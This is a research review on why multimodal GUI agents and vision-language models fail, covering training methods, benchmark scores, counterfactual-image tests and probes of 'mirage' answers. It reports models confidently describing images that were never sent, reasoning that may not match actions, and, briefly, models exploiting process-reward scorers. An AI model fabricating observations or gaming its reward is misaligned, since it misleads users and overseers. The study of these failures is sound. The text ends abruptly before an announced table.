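# Why multimodal agents fail unpredictably, and whether reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought help

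## How multimodal agents work and are trained

A multimodal agent is an AI model that takes in images and text and chooses actions to reach a goal. Many operate graphical user interfaces (GUIs). They receive a screenshot of a phone, website or desktop program and respond with a click, a swipe or typed text. Earlier automation software replayed recorded coordinates and broke when a button moved or a text field's name changed (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*). Since about 2023, developers have built agents on vision-language models (VLMs), which combine a language model with an image encoder and can handle screens that nobody scripted in advance.

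Agents' benchmark scores have risen quickly. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. The paper's best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks, while human testers completed 80.0%. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei et al., 2026) reports 75.9% on the same benchmark for an agent that runs on Google's Gemini-3-Flash.

Agents also fail in ways that an average score does not predict. In one of the 2024 tasks, the agent had to log an expense under a given category. It succeeded when the category was "Housing", which was already visible, but consistently failed when it was "Food", which a user reaches by scrolling sideways. One explanation is that agents apply memorised patterns, which are links between input and output fixed during training, when the task requires them to infer what to do from the current screen and instruction. Developers have hoped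 that reinforcement learning and written step-by-step reasoning would push agents towards inference. Knowing what happens during a task and what each kind of training rewards helps explain how one could test this.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the goal is "Turn on WiFi" and the phone shows its home screen. The agent receives the goal and a screenshot, and may write a line of reasoning, such as that the Wi-Fi switch is in the Settings app. It then outputs an action in a fixed format, in this case a command to open Settings. Software outside the model carries out the command, waits for the screen to settle and takes a new screenshot, which shows a menu. The agent receives this screenshot with the goal and a record of its earlier steps, and outputs a click with screen coordinates, perhaps on "Network & internet". After one or two more clicks, the Wi-Fi switch appears. The agent clicks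 it and, when the next screenshot shows the switch on, outputs a "status" action to report that the task is complete. AndroidWorld's code then queries the phone itself to check whether Wi-Fi is on.

If Wi-Fi was on from the start, the agent should check and stop, because a tap would turn it off. Rawles and colleagues found that their agents sometimes struggled with tasks like this, where the agent only had to confirm a setting.

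The written reasoning is called chain-of-thought (CoT), and agents differ in how much of it they produce. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained at ByteDance that sees only screenshots and writes a "thought" before each action. Its successor, UI-TARS-1.5, can write either a long chain-of-thought or just a short thought before the action, according to *CutVerse* (2026). Other agents output only the action.

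### The same loop in symbols

Researchers usually formalise this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of decision-making in which the agent sees only part of the situation. Hu and colleagues define it by eight ingredients:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the device. The state $s_t$ at step $t$ includes much that no screenshot shows, such as app memory, files and the network connection.
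- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions: clicks, scrolls, typed text and so on.
- $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations, usually screenshots, sometimes with a text list of the elements on the screen.
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ takes the device from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$. It is a probability because pages load slowly and pop-ups appear.
- $\mathcal{Z}(o_t \mid s_t, a_{t-1})$ is the probability of the observation $o_t$, given the state and the previous action.
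- $\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward, often 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.
- $H$ is the maximum number of steps.

Wang and colleagues add the user's goal $g$ explicitly. The agent is then a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, a rule that assigns a probability to each action given the goal and the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$. History matters because the state is hidden: a phone's home screen can look the same before a text message goes out and after. Training aims to raise the expected total reward,

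$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^H r_H\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways a run under the policy $\pi$ can go. With a single reward of 1 at the end and $\gamma = 1$, this is simply the probability of completing the task.

Chain-of-thought adds one more output. In the notation of *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), a UI-TARS agent at step $n$ predicts its reasoning $c_n$ and its action $a_n$ from the instruction $I$, a short history $H_n$ (here the last four steps) and the current screen $o_n$. The chain rule of probability splits that prediction in two:

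$$P(c_n, a_n \mid I, H_n, o_n) = P(c_n \mid I, H_n, o_n)\; P(a_n \mid c_n, I, H_n, o_n)$$

The last factor contains the reasoning $c_n$ along with everything else, but the formula does not force the action to depend on $c_n$. A model can write a sound plan and click somewhere else, or write a muddled one and click correctly. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the written reasoning and the resulting action. They have to measure it because the format does not guarantee it.

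### The parts of a vision-language model

Several open GUI agents build on Qwen2.5-VL, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025)). The image encoder cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels on a side and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The projector, which Qwen's developers call a merger, compresses each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector. Each compressed vector covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a full-size AndroidWorld screenshot of 1080 by 2400 pixels would produce about 3,300 vectors. These go into the language model's context just as the vectors for words do, and the model produces its output from both (*A failure of Imagination* (2026)). The newer Qwen3-VL has the same three parts, but it also feeds visual information from several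 layers of the encoder into the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025)).

The model's output is all text, including its clicks. UI-TARS writes a click position as two numbers from 0 to 1000, so the middle of the screen is 500, 500. Finding the place an instruction refers to is called grounding. The model has to learn the link between the image vectors and these numbers in training, because no component computes the position geometrically from the image. But it can also produce plausible numbers because similar instructions came with similar numbers in its training data, and the output looks the same either way.

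### Pretraining and imitation

Qwen2.5-VL's developers first trained the image encoder with a CLIP-style method, which teaches a model to match pictures with their descriptions. They then trained all three parts together, first on questions about images and later on long videos. To turn such a general model into an agent, developers typically continue pretraining on interface data, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reinforcement learning or a related method. To make UI-TARS, Qin and colleagues trained the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of the earlier Qwen2-VL on roughly 50 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of data). The training data included descriptions of screen elements, their coordinates and recorded sequences of actions.

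In SFT the model learns to reproduce example answers or recorded actions. The training objective is the same as in continued pretraining, as Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_t$ for the next token of the example and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The loss falls as the model gives $x_t$ a higher probability, regardless of how the model arrives at that probability.

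Imitation has a known weakness on long tasks, because one wrong click can bring up a screen that no demonstration contains, and the model has no examples of how to get back. Hu and colleagues note that if a task has $H$ steps and the error rate per step is $\epsilon$, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to $H\epsilon$. In the worst case, however, the total cost grows in proportion to $H^2\epsilon$, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total cost.

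### Learning from preferences and from reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs: a better output $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$. For UI-TARS, annotators found mistakes in the agent's own runs and supplied the corrected action, which gave such pairs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right)\right]$$

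where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the new model to that copy, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the better output gains probability relative to the worse one. Many authors file DPO under reinforcement learning although the model need not act during training, so a published comparison of "SFT" and "RL" agents may include DPO models on the RL side.

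Reinforcement learning (RL) in the narrower sense lets the model make its own attempts and scores them. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem, each attempt gets a reward $r_i$, and the method computes an advantage for each:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

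Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean $\mu$ is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation $s$ is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and last attempts more probable and the middle two less probable, within limits on how far the model can change in one step. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

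For GUI agents, the reward is often a simple rule that a program can check against recorded data, such as whether the click landed inside the target's bounding box, whether the action is of the right type, or whether the output is in the required format. These rules are easy to check and leave little room for dispute, but they are narrow. For example, a click one pixel outside the box gets the same zero reward as a click at the far end of the screen.

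These rewards also don't measure whether the reasoning was correct. Suppose two of the four attempts hit the "Confirm" button, one after a thought that quotes the label and the other after a thought that describes a different screen. Both get +1, and the update raises the probability of each whole output, including the mistaken thought. A reward on the final answer to a question works the same way. Process rewards score the intermediate steps instead, but Yao and colleagues note that they take more computation and that models can learn to exploit the scorer.

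A habit can also survive GRPO training. If "Confirm" sits at the bottom right on 95 of 100 training screens and a model always clicks there, every attempt on those 95 screens earns 1, all advantages are zero, and those screens don't change the model. The other five screens could correct the habit, but only if at least one attempt in the group happens to click the right place. The reward rule alone doesn't weaken such a habit, though RL on varied screens may well do so.

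### Steps and whole tasks

Studies of GUI agents report four different scores that are easy to confuse. The table gives their definitions from *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025), with the paper's results for the 7-billion-parameter SFT version of UI-TARS on AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks. In one condition the model got only the overall goal. In the other it also got an instruction for each step, such as "tap the add button".

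| Score | What counts as correct | Goal only | With step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-type accuracy | The right kind of action, e.g. a click and not a scroll | 83.9% | 97.7% |
| Grounding accuracy | The right position on the screen | 71.9% | 87.8% |
| Step success | The right action with the right details (position, text, direction) | 71.8% | 89.6% |
| Task success | The whole task | 22% | 55% |

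Cheng and colleagues accept a click within 14% of the recorded position on a normalised scale, a tolerance that could include a neighbouring button on a crowded screen.

Agents complete whole tasks much less often than single steps because the chance of an error grows with each step. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95 and the steps are independent, all ten steps of a task succeed with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Wang and colleagues report that tasks average 14.3 steps in AndroidWorld and 27.8 in the harder MobileWorld benchmark. At those lengths, a 95% success rate per step gives task success rates of about 48% and 24%. To complete a ten-step task 90% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of about 99% per step.

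The steps in a real task are not independent. AndroidControl's test set has about 6.5 screens per task, so if they were, a step accuracy of 71.8% would give a task success rate of roughly 12% ($0.718^{6.5}$), well below the 22% in the table. Some of the gap probably arises because errors cluster in hard tasks and because short tasks are easier to finish. On a live device, an agent can also notice a wrong turn and go back. Comparing its actions with a recording gives no credit for such recoveries and counts valid alternative routes as errors, so Rawles and colleagues check the phone's final state instead. They also found that results varied between runs of the same task, so some later studies repeat each task and report how often at least one attempt succeeds (pass@k) or all of them do (pass^k).

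### Reading the button or repeating its position

These scores don't measure how an agent arrived at a correct click. Cheng and colleagues give the example of confirm buttons, which usually appear at the bottom right. An agent that clicks "Confirm" may have used the button's label, or it may have learned that such buttons appear in that corner. Both methods produce the same click and the same score on an ordinary screen, so even a large test set of ordinary screens cannot distinguish them.

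A changed screen can. Move the button to the top left, and an agent that uses the label will follow it while an agent that relies on position will click the empty corner. Remove the button altogether, and the first agent should stop, go back or look elsewhere, whereas the second will click as before. An experiment of this kind is a probe on the input. Cheng and colleagues express its result as a drop in accuracy,

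$$\Delta_P = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Acc}(\pi(s, g)) - \text{Acc}(\pi(P(s), g))\right],$$

where $P$ is the change made to the screen $s$ and accuracy still means agreement with the original correct action. How to interpret the number depends on the change. If $P$ removes the evidence that the action requires, a small drop is a bad sign, because the agent gives the old answer without the evidence. If $P$ leaves the evidence in place and alters something irrelevant, a small drop is a good sign.

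The results of input probes can be hard to interpret. Few training images show a black rectangle over a button, so an agent may fail because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because it relied on a memorised position. Similarly, if "Cancel" is still visible on the left of a dialog box, a click on the blank space to its right may be a reasonable inference from the layout. Good experiments therefore use several kinds of change and record which wrong actions the agent takes as well as how often it fails.

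The other kind of probe examines the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an output. Researchers can train a small classifier to predict a fact from them, such as whether the button is present. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the activations and see whether the click changes. This requires access to the model's weights, which is partly why so much of the probing has used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rather than the leading commercial systems.

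## Altered and missing images: when the model answers from prior knowledge

Moving a "Confirm" button to an unusual corner tests whether an agent uses the label or a remembered position. Pictures of familiar things allow a cleaner version of the same test, because the usual answer is common knowledge. If a picture shows a dog with five legs, a model that counts them will answer five, while a model that relies on what it learned in training will answer four. Researchers have also removed the pictures to find out how many questions about images a model can answer without seeing them. The models in these experiments answer questions and do not click on anything, but most agents run on the same kind of VLM.

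### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, built a set of 1,392 test images in seven groups. For the animals, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known species, and Google's Gemini-2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers threw out pictures in which the extra leg was unclear, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, each at three sizes. Image generators also made the altered logos, such as an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe. Computer scripts drew everything else:

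- national flags with one star or stripe too many or too few
- chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) positions with one piece missing or replaced
- game boards with an extra or missing row or column
- well-known optical illusions, half of them redrawn so that the textbook answer is wrong
- grids in which the number of circles or tally marks rises evenly from the edge to the centre, except in one odd cell

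The questions were neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" For each image, the researchers specified in advance the answer a model would give if it relied on expectation. They call the share of such answers the bias rate.

The test covered five models. Gemini-2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini reason before they answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 ran without reasoning. All five scored 100% on a check with 66 unaltered images. On the altered images in the test set, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones expected for the unaltered versions.

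| Images | Accuracy | Expected answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Grids with an odd cell | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean of the seven groups | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The illusion questions raise the mean accuracy. They have yes-or-no answers and half the pictures are originals, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50%. The models averaged 78% on the originals and 24% on the redrawn versions. Without the illusions, mean accuracy drops to about 11% and the share of expected answers rises to about 80%. The researchers invented the grids, so no model can have memorised the right count for a cell, and the expected answer comes from the neighbouring cells. A model that fills in the odd cell from its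 neighbours is not recalling a fact, though it is still failing to look closely.

People have little trouble with the altered pictures if they have time to look. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 volunteers, and those who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs on the altered ones correctly 93.75% of the time. Those who had a fifth of a second managed 50%, and they too tended to answer with the usual number of legs. The models had no time limit. When they were shown the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, they correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time, although "no" was always the right answer.

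Their mistakes were also very stable. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times on every question, the models repeated their most common answer about 93% of the time, and at least one of the five answers was correct on only 26.55% of questions. Retrying will therefore rarely fix an agent's error of this kind, though it can fix a random one. These errors are easy to predict once one knows what the picture shows, but a benchmark average gives little indication of when they will occur.

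Instructions helped little. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and go by what is visible raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Removing the background helped much more, raising accuracy to 38.14% and lowering the bias rate to 35.12%. Since the counted parts stayed in the picture, much of the original failure must have come from the background, which makes the subject easy to recognise.

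Some models did count. Molmo and Moondream are open models trained to point at objects by giving coordinates, a form of grounding. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, counted the legs of 74.36% of the altered animals correctly. Molmo's 72-billion-parameter version reached 90.11% on the animal questions where it pointed, but it often answered without pointing. OpenAI's o4-mini, given tools for cropping and zooming, used them on 29.66% of questions and scored 51.59% on those, against 25.08% overall. Because the model chose when to use the tools, the difference may partly reflect which questions it used them on.

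The evidence on reasoning is mixed. For o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok-4, accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens to about 40% and then fell. The share of expected answers, which suggest recall rather than counting, kept falling, so the eventual drop in accuracy came from more miscounts. Models may attend less to the image as their reasoning grows, but hard questions also tend to draw out longer reasoning, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 30.72% on the whole set, and Grok-4 scored 17.71%. GPT-5's gain was uneven, with 84.72% of the chess-piece questions right but only 4.76% of the animal questions.

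### Following the fifth leg through a model

A wrong answer could mean that the image encoder missed the extra leg, or that the encoder registered it and the rest of the model failed to use it. To find out, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes. A linear probe takes the activations $h$ at some point in the model and computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the animal has five legs, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples. The model itself stays frozen. In this case the researchers trained on 5,598 pictures of four-legged and five-legged mammals and tested on 696 others. They repeated the experiment with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, for which no number is the usual one.

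The weights of the five models above are not public, so the researchers probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, a very small open model with a 400-million-parameter image encoder and a 500-million-parameter language model.

| Where the answer comes from | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
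| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% |

The information about the fifth leg weakens slightly through the model's layers, but most of it is still there at the last one. Accuracy collapses to 49.71% only in the model's answers. LLaVA-OneVision-S answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, and a model that always answers "four" scores 50% when half the animals have four legs.

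One possible reason a fact can be present in the last layer but absent from the answer is that the probe used activations averaged over many input positions, whereas a language model produces its next word from the final position. The leg count may be present at the positions that hold the image but never reach the final one.

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can separate the two classes of picture, but not what distinguishes the classes or whether the model uses that information. The five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing, which may have left faint traces that the probe could detect instead of the extra leg. This is less of a concern because the probes did even better on plain rectangles, which should have no such traces.

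Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model's memorised knowledge overrides what the encoder detects. The results on rectangles support this only in part. The model did better on rectangles than on animals, as this explanation predicts, but its answers still fell 34 points short of the last-layer probe, compared with 39 points for animals. So most of a gap this size can arise without prior knowledge, at least in a model this small. The stronger evidence for memorised knowledge is that nearly all of the model's wrong answers about animals were the same number.

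### Causes and partial remedies in newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models and more variety. Its 554 image pairs cover 379 subjects. Each pair has a normal image and an altered one, such as a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels or a Japanese flag with two red circles. Most of the counts were kept small because VLMs also miscount large numbers of ordinary objects. Each question offered four answers, including the true count and the usual one, so random guessing would score 25%.

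The 16 models tested were 14 open ones from the Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and two commercial models from mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. With reasoning switched off, the models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual count made up about 77% of the errors. The majority vote of 25 people per image was correct for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones.

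The 17.05% and 49.5% figures don't measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the images and the answer format differ, but they do show that the failure persisted. Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, behind the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Both commercial models might do better with reasoning on, and these results are a weak guide to the strongest models of late 2026, which usually reason before they answer.

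The models wrongly gave the usual count more often when the alteration removed something, such as one of four legs (64–67% of the time), than when it added something (22–36%).

Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the recalled answer. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, making the subject harder to recognise, accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points. Replacing "this parrot" with "this animal" in the question made almost no difference. They infer that the model recalls the usual count when it recognises the subject in the picture, whatever the question calls it. Vo and colleagues, however, had found that naming the subject lowered the accuracy of Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini by 4.75 points on average. Most of that drop came from the chess pieces, but accuracy on animals was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall.

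The other suspected cause is attention. At each position, a transformer weights the information it collects from other positions, and these attention weights indicate how much each part of the image contributes. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35.2% more attention when its answer was right than when it was wrong, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 19.6% more. But attention to the right parts doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Vo and colleagues describe an Audi logo with five rings, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five but answered "four".

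To test whether attention affects the answer, Alzahrani and colleagues changed it directly. Before a transformer turns its raw attention scores $z_j$ into weights, they added a constant to the score of every position $j$ that covers a counted part:

$$\tilde{z}_j = z_j + \log \alpha$$

This multiplies those positions' share by $\alpha$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If the counted parts of the image had 10% of the attention and $\alpha$ is 3, they end up with $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25\%$. In some settings, the researchers also hid the rest of the image from the selected parts of the model.

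| Change | Models | Gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything but the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points |
| A warning that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 points |
| Reasoning switched on | 4 | +3.8 points |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points |

These gains are all small next to the 42-point drop they were meant to repair. The attention result is also a best case, because the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model and used hand-drawn boxes marking the counted parts, which an agent in use would not have. Still, it is the only one of these experiments to intervene inside the model. The intervention adds no information to the image, so the extra correct answers must come from evidence the models already had. The gain from reasoning comes from a single run of four open models.

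The two studies found different effects of model size. Vo and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the answer expected from prior knowledge more often than the 7-billion version (67.94% against 52.56%), and the Pixtral models showed the same pattern. In CounterCount, larger models did better in every open model family except Gemma-3. Vo and colleagues compared only two pairs of models, so it looks doubtful that larger models are more biased in general.

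### Answers about images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, went further and sent no image at all. They wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, such as what number is on a licence plate, and asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several related models. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, rather than pointing out that the image was missing. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas plate number, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the same non-existent microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

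Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage, and the share of questions that produce one the mirage rate. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time when given a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than the same models reached through a programming interface, until the researchers added a line falsely saying there was one attachment. Developers usually build agents on the programming interface, so an agent whose screenshot fails to load may describe a plausible screen and carry on.

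The mirage rate concerns whether a model admits that it has no image. A separate measure, the mirage score, concerns how often it is right anyway:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and photographs. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly (47.9%) without the images and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is the ratio of the two, $47.9 / 76.0 \approx 63\%$.

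Asadi and colleagues computed mirage scores for GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three medical or biological and three general. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks the paper gives enough detail to work out the scores directly:

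| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (clinical cases) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
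| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

Asadi and colleagues write that in every case the accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their own results contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro, which scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points.

The mirage score also doesn't correct for lucky guesses. This version of MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so a model guessing at random without images would get 25% right. Measured against GPT-5.1's 76% accuracy with images, that gives a mirage score of $25 / 76 \approx 33\%$. Subtracting the 25% from both of GPT-5.1's results lowers its score from 63% to about 45%. The problem is worst for VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, because random guessing gets half of them right.

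### Is the model at fault, or the benchmark?

A high mirage score mainly indicates a fault in the benchmark, because many of the questions can be answered without the image, from their wording, general knowledge or copies in the training data. It does not mean that the model ignored the image when it had one, just as someone who can guess that the answer to a question about an unusual chest X-ray is "pneumonia" may still look at the X-ray.

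The clearest evidence against the benchmarks comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. Since the model has no image encoder, its success can only come from regularities in the questions.

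The researchers also tried to repair the benchmarks. They deleted every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark, and then tested the three models on the remainder with images. On MMMU-Pro the models still scored 67–73%, so they clearly used the images to answer questions that none of them had got right without them. On MicroVQA they scored between 15.4% and 23.2%, where random choice among five options gives 20%. Some drop was certain because the deletion leaves the hardest questions, but a fall to chance level means that the images hardly helped on this part of MicroVQA. The scores of 61.5–68.8% on the full benchmark did not show this.

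The models can be faulted for answering when they could have reported that the image was missing. Their written reasoning didn't reveal the problem, because it cited visual details just as it does when an image is present. When the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, GPT-5.1 was less accurate overall on all three benchmarks in the table, and in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. Another possible explanation is that asking for a guess leads to a less careful answer.

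### Looking for mirages in the activations

None of this establishes how often a model ignores an image it was given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such cases from the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

They first needed examples, but they had no direct way to tell whether a model had used an image, so they ran each question with and without the image and compared the replies. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the model replied without the image that it could not answer or was unsure, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage-like". They discarded unclear cases.

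A probe trained on such examples might learn only which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings where one led to a mirage-like reply and the other did not. Each pair has the same image and nearly the same question. They trained linear probes on these pairs and, for comparison, a simple classifier that used only the words of the reply. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to. Chance is 50%.

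| Model | Method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| | Words only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| | Words only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

The probes outperform the words of the reply in every column, so the activations hold information that the words don't. The margin is 13 points on VQA-RAD but only 1 to 3 points in two of the other comparisons. Early tests on the image encoder and the projector found no signal. That fits Vo and colleagues' finding that the trouble with the five-legged animals also began after the encoder.

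A different kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 71–97%. These figures are less impressive because the labels came from the same comparison. In the non-mirage-like cases, the model without the image had replied that it couldn't answer, and the researchers took the activations from text that included this reply. The probe may have detected little more than that refusal.

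Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text and makes no use of visual information. In the other, it builds a false picture internally and answers from that. To tell them apart, they measured how much the question alone helps a model towards the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $Q_\emptyset$ is an empty prompt, "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question by itself made the correct answer about three times as probable (if the logarithms are natural ones). On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question text made the correct answer less probable. The model still produced mirages there, which the researchers take as a sign of false internal pictures. They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is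 thin because a model can also give a confident wrong answer from text alone, with no internal picture.

The main weakness is that the label is a behavioural proxy. If a model answers "yes, the heart is enlarged" in similar words with and without the X-ray, the case counts as mirage-like whether the model ignored the X-ray or examined it and found that the heart is enlarged. The study is also purely correlational. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave it to future work to alter the activations and see whether the answers change.

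## Hidden buttons and zoomed screens: the Agent-ScanKit probes of 18 agents

The VLMs that miscounted legs or described missing pictures only had to answer questions. Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to agents that click, hiding or moving the button that an instruction refers to and checking whether the click changes. They ran 18 open agents, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ordinary benchmarks, and they give detailed probe results for 11 of them, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They posted the latest version of their paper on 3 October 2025, so the results apply to open agents of 2024 and 2025. It is an open question whether the leading commercial systems of late 2026 behave the same way.

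### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar screens

Of the five benchmarks, AndroidControl, AITZ and GUI-Odyssey contain recorded phone tasks. GUI-Act has phone and web tasks from another source, and OmniAct consists almost entirely of single clicks on websites and Windows desktops.

The better agents do well on AndroidControl. The six versions of UI-TARS complete 45–55% of its tasks when given an instruction for each step. The table shows results for six agents given only the overall goal, with the share of correct steps first and the share of completed tasks in brackets.

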